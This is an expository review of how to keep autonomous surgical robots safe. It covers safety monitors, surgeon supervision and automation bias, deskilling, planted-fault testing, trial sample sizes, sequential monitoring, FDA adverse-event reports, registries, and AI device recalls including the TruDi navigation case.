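STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, rechecks position by imaging the bowel after each stitch. Uncertainty thresholds would be most useful for robots controlled by learned models, such as SRT-H, but they are least dependable there because a model can assign high confidence to its output even when the anatomy is unlike anything in its training data.

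A forbidden zone starts with a scan on which someone marks the structures to protect. During the operation, a camera tracks markers on the drill and on the patient's bone, which gives the position *x* of the drill's tip relative to the bone. The registration consists of a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, which convert that position into a point *p* on the scan:

*p* = *Rx* + *t*

Many times a second, the software calculates the distance *d* from *p* to the nearest protected structure. It starts to stop the drill when

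*d* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* + *ε*

Here *v* is the drill's speed towards the structure, *τ* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the deceleration, and *ε* is the largest position error the engineers expect. With invented values of 10 millimetres a second, 0.05 seconds, 500 millimetres per second squared and 1 millimetre, the system has to trigger the brakes when the drill is 1.6 millimetres from the structure. If a person took 1.1 seconds to react, the drill would travel 11 millimetres before it began to slow.

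A forbidden zone protects the patient only if the registration is right. If the registration is wrong by three millimetres in the direction of a nerve, the drill is already 1.4 millimetres past the nerve's edge when the software calculates a distance of 1.6 millimetres. A second camera wouldn't catch this error if it relied on the same registration. An independent check has to locate the anatomy again, for example with a new image. The zone also can't protect tissue that has moved since the scan, or prevent injuries caused by something other than the drill, such as the clamp that holds the leg.

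The 14 novices in the German experiment drilled both with a system of this kind and without it. None injured a protected structure when using the system, while three cut into a large vein without it. But the system also stopped the drill needlessly, for instance when something blocked the camera's view, and the novices had to look up from the microscope to find out why. They took 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it, and rated their frustration at 15 out of 20 with it and 6.4 without. Three injuries are too few to estimate the benefit precisely, but needless stops are clearly a serious drawback.

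### Limits that change with the task

Fixed limits suit a drill better than a robot that handles objects, because the robot's correct behaviour changes as it works. A gripper, for example, should stay closed while carrying something and open to release it. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes a monitor that identifies the current subtask and applies its limits. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated failures, with strict limits and with limits one standard deviation looser.

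For sudden jumps of the instrument, the strict limits caught all ten failures, on average 1.7 seconds ahead, but raised false alarms in seven of the ten runs that ended without a failure. The looser limits raised no false alarms but missed every failure. For dropped blocks, both settings caught all six failures more than 11 seconds ahead, with one or two false alarms in ten runs. Engineers therefore have to choose limits separately for each kind of failure, and some kinds may have no good setting.

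*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) replaces the fixed limits with trained models. One model recognises the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and activates an error detector trained for that gesture. The monitor had an F1 score of 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors detected, and a perfect detector scores 1.

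The average time left to react was 1,693 milliseconds for moving blocks but 57 milliseconds for suturing. A person couldn't react in 57 milliseconds, so the monitor would have to stop the robot itself. With an F1 score of 0.76, it would also fairly often stop the robot needlessly or miss errors.

Both monitors checked the kinds of gestures a surgeon makes when operating by hand or through a robot. A learned robot might do the same task safely in an unfamiliar way, and the monitor could wrongly flag this as an error. Engineers would need to retune the monitor for the robot's movements, then make sure it still flagged the robot's mistakes.

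### Attention and deference

Supervisors struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. If a robot errs in 30 of 10,000 operations, a surgeon who supervises 200 a year will encounter an error about once every 20 months. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that clinicians' vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload.

In the German experiment, novices who had the protective system correctly answered an average of 1.0 out of 3 questions about the anatomy in front of them, compared with 1.64 without it. They were just as good at judging how far the drill was from important structures. This is weak evidence that automation draws attention away from the anatomy, because only one of four measures of awareness was worse and the participants were beginners.

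There is more evidence that people defer to wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice from an AI system greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice. The article also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is discouraging for anyone supervising a robot whose work is too fine to judge.

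Training and explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. A display that explains why a robot chose a duct could therefore make a surgeon more willing to let the robot clip the wrong one.

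Surgeons, too, can overrate AI output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so they had more often been too generous than too harsh. Surgeons can read written reasoning like this without hurrying, and spotting a plausible mistake while a robot is moving is probably harder.

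*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation. In *Automation in Surgery*, a survey of 213 German surgeons about navigation aids, respondents reported high trust in the aids and high reliance on them. High trust is justified if the aid is accurate, but it makes the surgeon a less useful check when the aid is wrong.

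### When people overrule a better machine

Even an attentive supervisor can make the result worse by intervening at the wrong times. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

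The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. At classifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

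Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule it. If that holds in surgery, a surgeon who cuts less accurately than a bone mill should be wary of correcting its cuts.

The objection to applying this result to surgery is that supervising a robot is a different kind of work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input on a question and a person then made the final decision on it. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The combined estimate from those three was a benefit, but its confidence interval ran from a moderate loss to a large gain. A surgeon who moves a tendon aside while a robot mills bone is doing a separate job, so the losses found elsewhere may not apply.

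The newer results are similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI had separate subtasks, though this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

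Medical trials fit the pattern only loosely. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support clearly helped human readers, raising the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. In a smaller trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians barely improved with the language model GPT-4, scoring 76% with it and 74% without it, even though the model alone scored 92%.

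Rare disasters barely affect these averages. A supervisor who prevented one death in every thousand operations would be well worth having but would hardly change an average score. To find out whether supervision helps in surgery, hospitals need to count the errors that supervisors catch and the harm their interventions cause.

### When supervision causes as many injuries as it prevents

The following example uses invented inputs. A robot makes a harmful error in 30 of 10,000 operations, and the supervisor catches nine of them. The supervisor also stops the robot needlessly in 2% of the other 9,970 operations, or about 199 times. Suppose that 5% of takeovers injure the patient, because the surgeon has to finish a partly completed operation by hand. The needless stops then cause

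9,970 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 10 injuries

The supervisor prevents at most nine injuries and causes about ten, so supervision would do slightly more harm than good, even though the supervisor catches almost a third of the robot's errors. The needless stops do so much harm because operations without an error outnumber those with one by more than 300 to 1.

The table shows what happens when one input changes. It also includes injuries during justified takeovers, which add about half an injury in the original example.

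| Change | Injuries without supervision | Injuries with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 31 |
| Supervisor catches 18 errors instead of 9 | 30 | 23 |
| Needless stops fall from 2% to 0.5% | 30 | 24 |
| Injuries fall from 5% of takeovers to 1% | 30 | 23 |
| Robot errs in 10 operations and supervisor catches 3 | 10 | 17 |

A small improvement would make supervision worthwhile. It would be enough if the supervisor caught 11 errors instead of nine, if needless stops fell to 1.7%, or if fewer than 4.3% of takeovers caused an injury. A hospital might make takeovers that safe by having surgeons practise them, or by choosing a robot that pauses in a safe position and shows what it has already cut.

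The most troubling case is the last row of the table, where the robot makes a third as many errors and the supervisor catches the same share of them. Needless stops still occur at the old rate, however, and cause about ten injuries, as many as the robot would cause unsupervised. As a robot improves, its supervisors have to become more selective about stopping it.

The example treats all injuries as equally bad, which may understate the supervisor's value. If the robot's errors tend to sever arteries and a takeover usually causes only a slightly worse implant position, preventing nine severed arteries is worth causing ten slightly misplaced implants. The example also assumes that a needless stop always leads to a takeover. If the surgeon can pause the robot, look, and let it continue, most needless stops might add only a minute or two. A safe way to resume is therefore among the most valuable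 features a manufacturer can provide.

Resuming isn't always simple, however. *Evidence for robots* describes a series of ROBODOC hip replacements in which 9.3% of cases had technical complications. In some, milling was interrupted and the surgeon had to register the bone again, which can itself introduce error.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who rarely operates by hand may also become worse at taking over. The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

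This study was observational, as Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards,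 but the researchers found no lasting improvement after adjusting for differences between the patients.

The trial is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, only slightly less than the Polish drop. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Most of the doctors used AI for only 100 to 300 colonoscopies, and skill might fade more after years of use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as another reassuring sign.

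Finding a polyp is also a different skill from milling a thighbone by hand. In a second German experiment, 21 medical students practised drilling the artificial skull five times, some with the protective system and some without. Afterwards, all of them drilled without it and injured nothing. This shows that beginners can learn with such a system, but the experiment did not test whether experts keep a skill they have stopped using.

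A surgeon whose robot does nearly all the cutting would have far less practice than the doctors in any of these studies. A surgeon who can no longer complete the operation by hand can stop the robot but can't properly take over. Hospitals should therefore schedule some manual operations or simulator sessions for supervising surgeons, and check their results, instead of waiting for better evidence.

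### The case for keeping a surgeon present

The strongest reason to keep a surgeon in the room, even if supervisors catch few errors and sometimes cause injuries, is the other work the surgeon does. Surgeons approve the plan, check the registration, move soft tissue out of the way and respond to bleeding that the robot didn't cause. They also finish the operation when the robot stops by itself, as sometimes happened in the US trial of TSolution One.

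Testing also can't reveal everything that might go wrong. A robot may encounter anatomy that its developers excluded from their experiments, as SRT-H's developers did, or fail in a way that nobody foresaw. The meta-analyses aren't evidence against having a surgeon handle these cases, because a robot that can't handle them wouldn't do better alone.

For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a medical centre in Tennessee. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They wanted the surgeon to oversee decisions, adapt to changes and step in if necessary.

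More than half of respondents (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have surgery with a robot that did some things by itself. Somewhat under half were as willing if the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. This roughly matches the division of work in a bone mill, in which the robot cuts and the surgeon decides where.

The patients also worried that surgeons would come to depend on the robot. One asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Three-quarters wanted to know beforehand how the surgeon would handle a system failure. A hospital can answer that question honestly only if it knows how often its surgeons take over from the robot and what happens when they do.

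The study was small, took place at one centre and was based on hypothetical operations. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and the interviewers began by describing the robots' benefits. Some patients saw that robots could bring surgery to places with few surgeons, which would be difficult if every robot needed a surgeon beside it. Still, a unanimous answer from 50 people is good evidence that a hospital shouldn't remove the surgeon without telling patients.

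A sensible rule would have the surgeon stop the robot for a short list of visible dangers, such as soft tissue in the cutter's path, heavy bleeding or a leg that has moved, rather than overrule it on every doubtful cut. For deviations too small to see, the surgeon would rely on the monitors and on measurements taken after the operation. Keeping a surgeon present mainly to take the blame for errors nobody could have seen doesn't protect the patient.

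### Testing supervision with planted faults

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that developers have to validate along with the rest of the workflow. It also assesses a system's risk before taking human review into account. The same approach suits surgical robots.

Simulation lets testers safely find out how surgeons respond when something goes wrong. Researchers tested the gesture-based monitor by running the control software of Raven II, a real research robot, in a simulated environment and injecting software faults. Testers could put a surgeon in front of the same kind of simulator, then shift the registration by three millimetres, move a ligament into the cutter's path, freeze the camera image or make the robot lose power halfway through a cut.

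Some of the faults should come without a warning, since an alarm would test only whether the surgeon responds to alarms. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a similar test with drivers, who watched a simulated car steer itself along a winding road and pulled a paddle to take control. On some trials they also had to count things they heard, which occupied part of their attention. A surgical version could have a nurse ask questions or an anaesthetist report a change in blood pressure.

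*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures drivers' reaction time and also how well they take over, both objectively and in the drivers' own opinion. Simulated takeovers for surgeons should also test more than reaction time, by having the surgeon finish the operation on a plastic bone that the robot has partly milled. The testers can then scan the bone to see whether the takeover made the result better or worse. These tests would show what share of takeovers cause harm, which is the figure hospitals are least likely to have.

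The rest of the operating team should practise responding to faults with the surgeon, who depends on them to remove the robot and supply other instruments. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, recommends agreeing on the steps in advance and practising them as a team in simulation.

Most runs should contain no fault. If half the runs contain faults, surgeons will expect trouble and catch more errors than they would in routine operations. Testers also need fault-free runs to measure how often surgeons stop needlessly. To be 95% confident that surgeons needlessly stop fewer than 2% of operations, testers would need 149 fault-free runs without a needless stop. They can spread these runs over many surgeons and use recordings for some, but a dozen runs can't show that needless stops are rare.

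The testers should then repeat the same runs with the robot and its monitors alone. For each kind of fault, the difference between the two sets of results shows what the surgeon contributes. If surgeons often catch a ligament in the cutter's path but never a shifted registration, the manufacturer should keep them watching the ligament and add an independent position check for the registration.

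## Finding rare harms after release

Planted faults test how surgeons respond to failures that someone has already thought of. A harm that nobody foresaw, or that affects one patient in several hundred, may not become visible until the robot is on sale and thousands of people have had the operation.

Gallbladder removal carries a well-known risk of this kind. The surgeon can mistake the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, for the gallbladder's own duct and clip or cut it. A future version of SRT-H could make the same mistake.

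Suppose the bile duct is injured in 0.3% of gallbladder removals. Published rates depend on which injuries researchers count and how difficult the operations are. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 0.08% to 0.3% from large studies. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2025 review, reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned keyhole operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. For injuries of every kind, its rates are 0.4% for planned operations and 0.8% for emergencies. The assumed 0.3% is therefore high for major injuries in planned surgery and somewhat low for all injuries.

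### How many patients a trial would need

The binomial bound used for SRT-H's eight gallbladders also gives *n*, the number of injury-free operations needed to rule out a rate of 0.3% with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 1,000

One injury during the test raises the requirement to about 1,580 operations. Even a robot that injured 0.1% of patients, a third of the assumed rate for surgeons, would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury.

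A trial that compares the robot with surgeons needs far more patients. Let *p*₁ = 0.003 be the surgeons' rate and *p*₂ = 0.0015 the robot's, with *n* patients in each group. The difference between the observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

A two-sided 5% test detects a difference when the observed gap is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true gap has to be another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.802 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

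*n* = 2.802² × 0.00449 / 0.0015² ≈ 15,700 patients per group

The trial's result would depend on comparing about 47 injuries in one group with about 24 in the other. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the trial would need about 47,000 patients per group. The long Korean trial of robotic knee replacement, which was large for its field, had 1,406 patients in total.

Trials can also miss a large increase in harm. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found bile duct injuries in 0.72% of patients whose surgeons used a robot and 0.23% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. A trial would need about 3,100 patients per group to detect this difference reliably. The injury rate was about three times as high with the robot among low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike, so known differences in patient risk don't explain the gap, though surgeons'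 inexperience with the robot might. Surgeons controlled these robots, so the result is weak evidence about autonomous ones, but it shows that even an increase this large may be found only in the records of patients already treated.

### The limits of testing software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. Engineers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

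Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a run without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 good hours, the observer should therefore give only even odds on another 1,000.

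Fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Adding a second system to catch the first one's mistakes may not solve the problem, because both can fail on the same inputs. If each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. In surgery, if a robot errs in 1% of operations and its monitor misses 1% of errors on a test bench, the rate of uncaught errors in patients could still be higher than one in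 10,000, because unusual anatomy could cause both to fail.

Surgery, however, needs much less reliability than flight. Littlewood and Strigini mention that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because people doing the same work fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli classify more than one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability, a range in which testing can measure failure rates. A robot that injured the bile duct in 0.3% of one-hour operations would fall in that range. Testing surgical robots is still difficult because the most useful tests are operations on patients.

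Simulation is cheaper, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once computers make huge numbers of tests practical, the main doubt is whether the tests are right. Ten million simulated operations would not reveal a harm caused by tissue that the simulator represents wrongly.

### Using evidence about the design

The reply to this argument is that testers always know something about a machine beforehand. Engineers have checked its design, and similar machines may have a good record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much such knowledge could reduce the road testing needed for self-driving cars. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. An assessor who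 is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million.

The method is deliberately cautious. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*. Of all the beliefs consistent with that statement, the method uses the one least favourable to the machine. If no failures occur, the number of tests needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* is

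*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / ln[(1 − *ε*)/(1 − *p*)]

For the gallbladder robot, let *p* be 0.3% and *ε* be 0.003%, a hundred times lower.

| Confidence beforehand that the robot meets the goal | Injury-free operations needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 250 |
| 50% | About 990 |
| 10% | About 1,730 |
| Standard calculation, ignoring earlier evidence | About 1,000 |

Strong evidence about the design would reduce the number of operations needed by three-quarters, while weak evidence would lead a cautious assessor to ask for more than the standard number.

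The argument depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a design method by its record. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, 90% confidence requires eight similar robots that all met the goal. Showing that one of them had an injury rate below 0.003% would take about 100,000 operations without an injury.

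Zhao and colleagues expect the confidence to come mainly from simple safety systems that engineers can verify thoroughly. A surgical equivalent is the forbidden zone, which could justify confidence that the tool stays away from a marked structure, but not that someone marked the correct structure.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that one operation's result doesn't affect the odds of the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that the results are independent. That doubt is reasonable in surgery because a thousand operations by the same few surgeons on similar patients may be less informative than a thousand varied ones.

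A single failure can also eliminate the reduction in testing. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, which uses a stricter claim, a test with one death required 3.9 billion miles under their method, compared with about one billion under two common methods that don't use knowledge of the design. So evidence about the design can justify starting with fewer patients, but it can't replace counting injuries afterwards.

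### Sequential monitoring

Hospitals can check a robot's record after every operation, instead of waiting for a fixed number of operations, by using the sequential probability ratio test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for wartime factory inspection. The example below applies the test to a robot whose expected injury rate is 0.3%.

1. Before starting, the hospitals choose a rate that would worry them, here 0.6%. They also choose how often they can tolerate a false alarm (5%) and how often they can tolerate missing a doubling (20%, which gives 80% power).
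2. The score starts at zero.
3. Each injury adds ln(0.006/0.003) = 0.693 to the score. Each operation without an injury changes it by ln(0.994/0.997) = −0.00301.
4. If the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, the test raises an alarm.
5. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56, the hospitals conclude that the rate has not doubled and start a new test.
6. Between those limits, they add the next operation.

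The score measures how much better the results fit double the expected injury rate than the expected rate itself. One injury raises the score by the same amount that 230 uneventful operations lower it. The table gives the limits as counts.

| Injuries so far | Alarm if the latest injury came by operation | No doubling if the count stays the same until operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 518 |
| 2 | – | 980 |
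| 5 | 235 | 1,673 |
| 6 | 466 | 1,904 |
| 8 | 928 | 2,366 |
| 10 | 1,390 | 2,828 |

If the rate has doubled, the score rises by an average of 0.006 × 0.693 − 0.994 × 0.00301 = 0.00116 per operation. The test ends at the upper limit 80% of the time and at the lower limit 20%, so the average final score is 0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56 = 1.91. The test therefore needs about 1,600 operations on average to reach a decision (1.91 ÷ 0.00116). A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need roughly 2,700.

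In those 1,600 operations, about ten patients will have suffered an injury, five more than expected. A hospital that does 300 of these operations a year would take more than five years to reach 1,600, but 50 such hospitals pooling their results would take about six weeks.

Repeating the test makes false alarms accumulate. If harms occurred at the normal rate, hospitals performing 30,000 operations a year would complete about 20 tests, with a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test would reduce the yearly chance to about 2%, but if the rate of harm had doubled, hospitals would then need about 4,300 operations on average to reach a decision. Hospitals could reasonably use the more sensitive test to start an investigation and the stricter one as evidence for withdrawing the robot.

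A change in the patients can also trigger an alarm. In the gallbladder study, the injury rate in ordinary keyhole surgery was 0.15% among low-risk patients and 0.33% among high-risk ones. If surgeons began using the robot on higher-risk patients, the injury rate could double with no change in the robot. Hospitals can allow for this by replacing the fixed 0.3% with an expected rate for each patient.

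Setting the expected rate requires good records of existing surgery. Klos, Gregořík and colleagues (2023) began the study reported in *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* because nobody knew the rate of these injuries in the Czech Republic. The rate also changes over time. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which it fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014. A robot that only matched surgeons of the late 1990s would therefore injure bile ducts about three times as often as surgeons did in 2010–2014.

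Some injuries also take time to appear. Bile usually leaks soon after surgery, but a damaged duct can narrow much later. Hospitals should therefore record an operation as injury-free only after a set period of follow-up. This delay means the test results lag behind current practice.

### Reports to the FDA

The best-known source of information on harm from devices in the United States, the FDA's public database of adverse events (MAUDE), is much cruder than this. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that each report describes a death or injury to which a device may have contributed, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must submit reports, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily.

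*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used software to extract 10,624 reports about robots for keyhole surgery, chiefly the da Vinci, from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, from about 1.75 million operations. Common malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient (14.7% of reports) and electrical sparks from instruments (10.5%).

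The reports are more useful for finding ways a robot can fail than for measuring how often it does. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. The robots may have malfunctioned more often, or manufacturers may have reported more of the malfunctions. The steady rate of serious harm fits the second explanation better, but doesn't prove it.

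Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, and comparisons with other sources suggest the true rates are much higher. Studies at individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in the database, although some hospitals may have counted trivial faults. The database also shows only 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations, while later research found 720 bile duct injuries per 100,000 patients who had robotic gallbladder surgery. The periods and operations differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that staff regard a cut duct as a complication of surgery rather than a device problem to report. With an autonomous robot, it would be both, so staff would need instructions to report such injuries whether or not the robot seemed to malfunction.

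The reports also leave out details needed to interpret them. Alemzadeh and colleagues could not identify the type of surgery in 46% of the reports. They also found 160 injuries that reporters had filed as malfunctions or under "other". The database doesn't record how many operations were performed, so they took those figures from the manufacturer, partly from its investor presentations.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review, still describes this study as the most comprehensive source on adverse events. The study's data end four years before AquaBeam reached the US market. More recent reports cover particular robots. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, hardware failures during surgery made up 304 of 546 events.

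### Registries and machine logs

A registry collects information about every operation of a given type, including those that go well, so researchers can calculate how often harm occurs and compare that rate with those of other treatments. In 2007, Australia's national joint registry found that patients with DePuy's ASR hip implant were having repeat operations unusually often. The company recalled the implant worldwide in 2010. Registries can reveal such problems even when no one suspects the device in any individual case.

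Gumbs and colleagues want France to fund clinical registries as national infrastructure and to give new digital and robotic technologies early access alongside a three-year experimental registry. To help with autonomous robots, the registry would need to record the software version, whether the surgeon took over, and why. Otherwise, the average results for the whole product could hide the harm caused by a bad update.

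Robots can also log data such as the planned and actual tool paths, the registration error, unexpected forces, pauses and overrides. These logs are useful because they record warning signs, which occur more often than injuries. If a robot normally has to correct its grip near the bile duct in 3% of operations, a sequential test like the one above could show whether that rate had doubled using about 160 operations on average, a tenth of the number needed when counting injuries.

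A warning sign is only a surrogate for harm, however, so someone has to show that it predicts harm. In the German hip trial, ROBODOC's logs might have shown accurate milling even in patients with torn muscles. Logs therefore need to be linked to patients' later records. Hospitals or an independent body should also have access to the logs, because otherwise the manufacturer would control any investigation that relied on them.

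### Recalls and the TruDi case

Recalls show which problems became serious enough for a manufacturer to act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

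The researchers found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. But only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study from June 2026, also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the strongest predictors of recall. Both findings support testing before release, although neither study shows that the missing tests caused the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so their count may miss faults that companies fixed through those updates.

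A Reuters investigation from February 2026, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), shows how hard it is to judge a single device from reports. It covers the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. Acclarent, which says in court filings that it only distributed the system, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

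At least ten people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

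Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The reply is correct about what an individual report can prove, but the increase still needs explaining. Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. Use of the system would have had to grow roughly ninefold to account for this, unless hospitals also became more willing to report problems. The two strokes are weaker evidence against the software than two unrelated cases would be, because the same surgeon performed both operations, according to the lawsuits. To settle the question, investigators would need data missing from the public reports, namely the number of operations with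 each software version and logs comparing the instrument's displayed position with its true position.

The FDA also needs people who can investigate such patterns. Tuoi Tre News reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main technical units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency still applied the same rigorous standards and was recruiting.

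### When the software changes

The TruDi case began with an update to a device already on sale. Updates weaken earlier evidence because the new version may behave differently in the situations that matter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a reliability claim about one version of the software to be based on tests of that same version. Applied strictly, this rule would reset the count of successful operations to zero after every update.

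Zhao and colleagues' method gives the old version's record more weight the surer the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the gallbladder robot has completed the 250 injury-free operations it needed, given strong evidence about its design. An assessor who is 99% sure that the update makes it no worse would require about 70 more. One who is only 80% sure would require about 640, more than the original version needed, because good results from the old version can't remove the doubt about the change.

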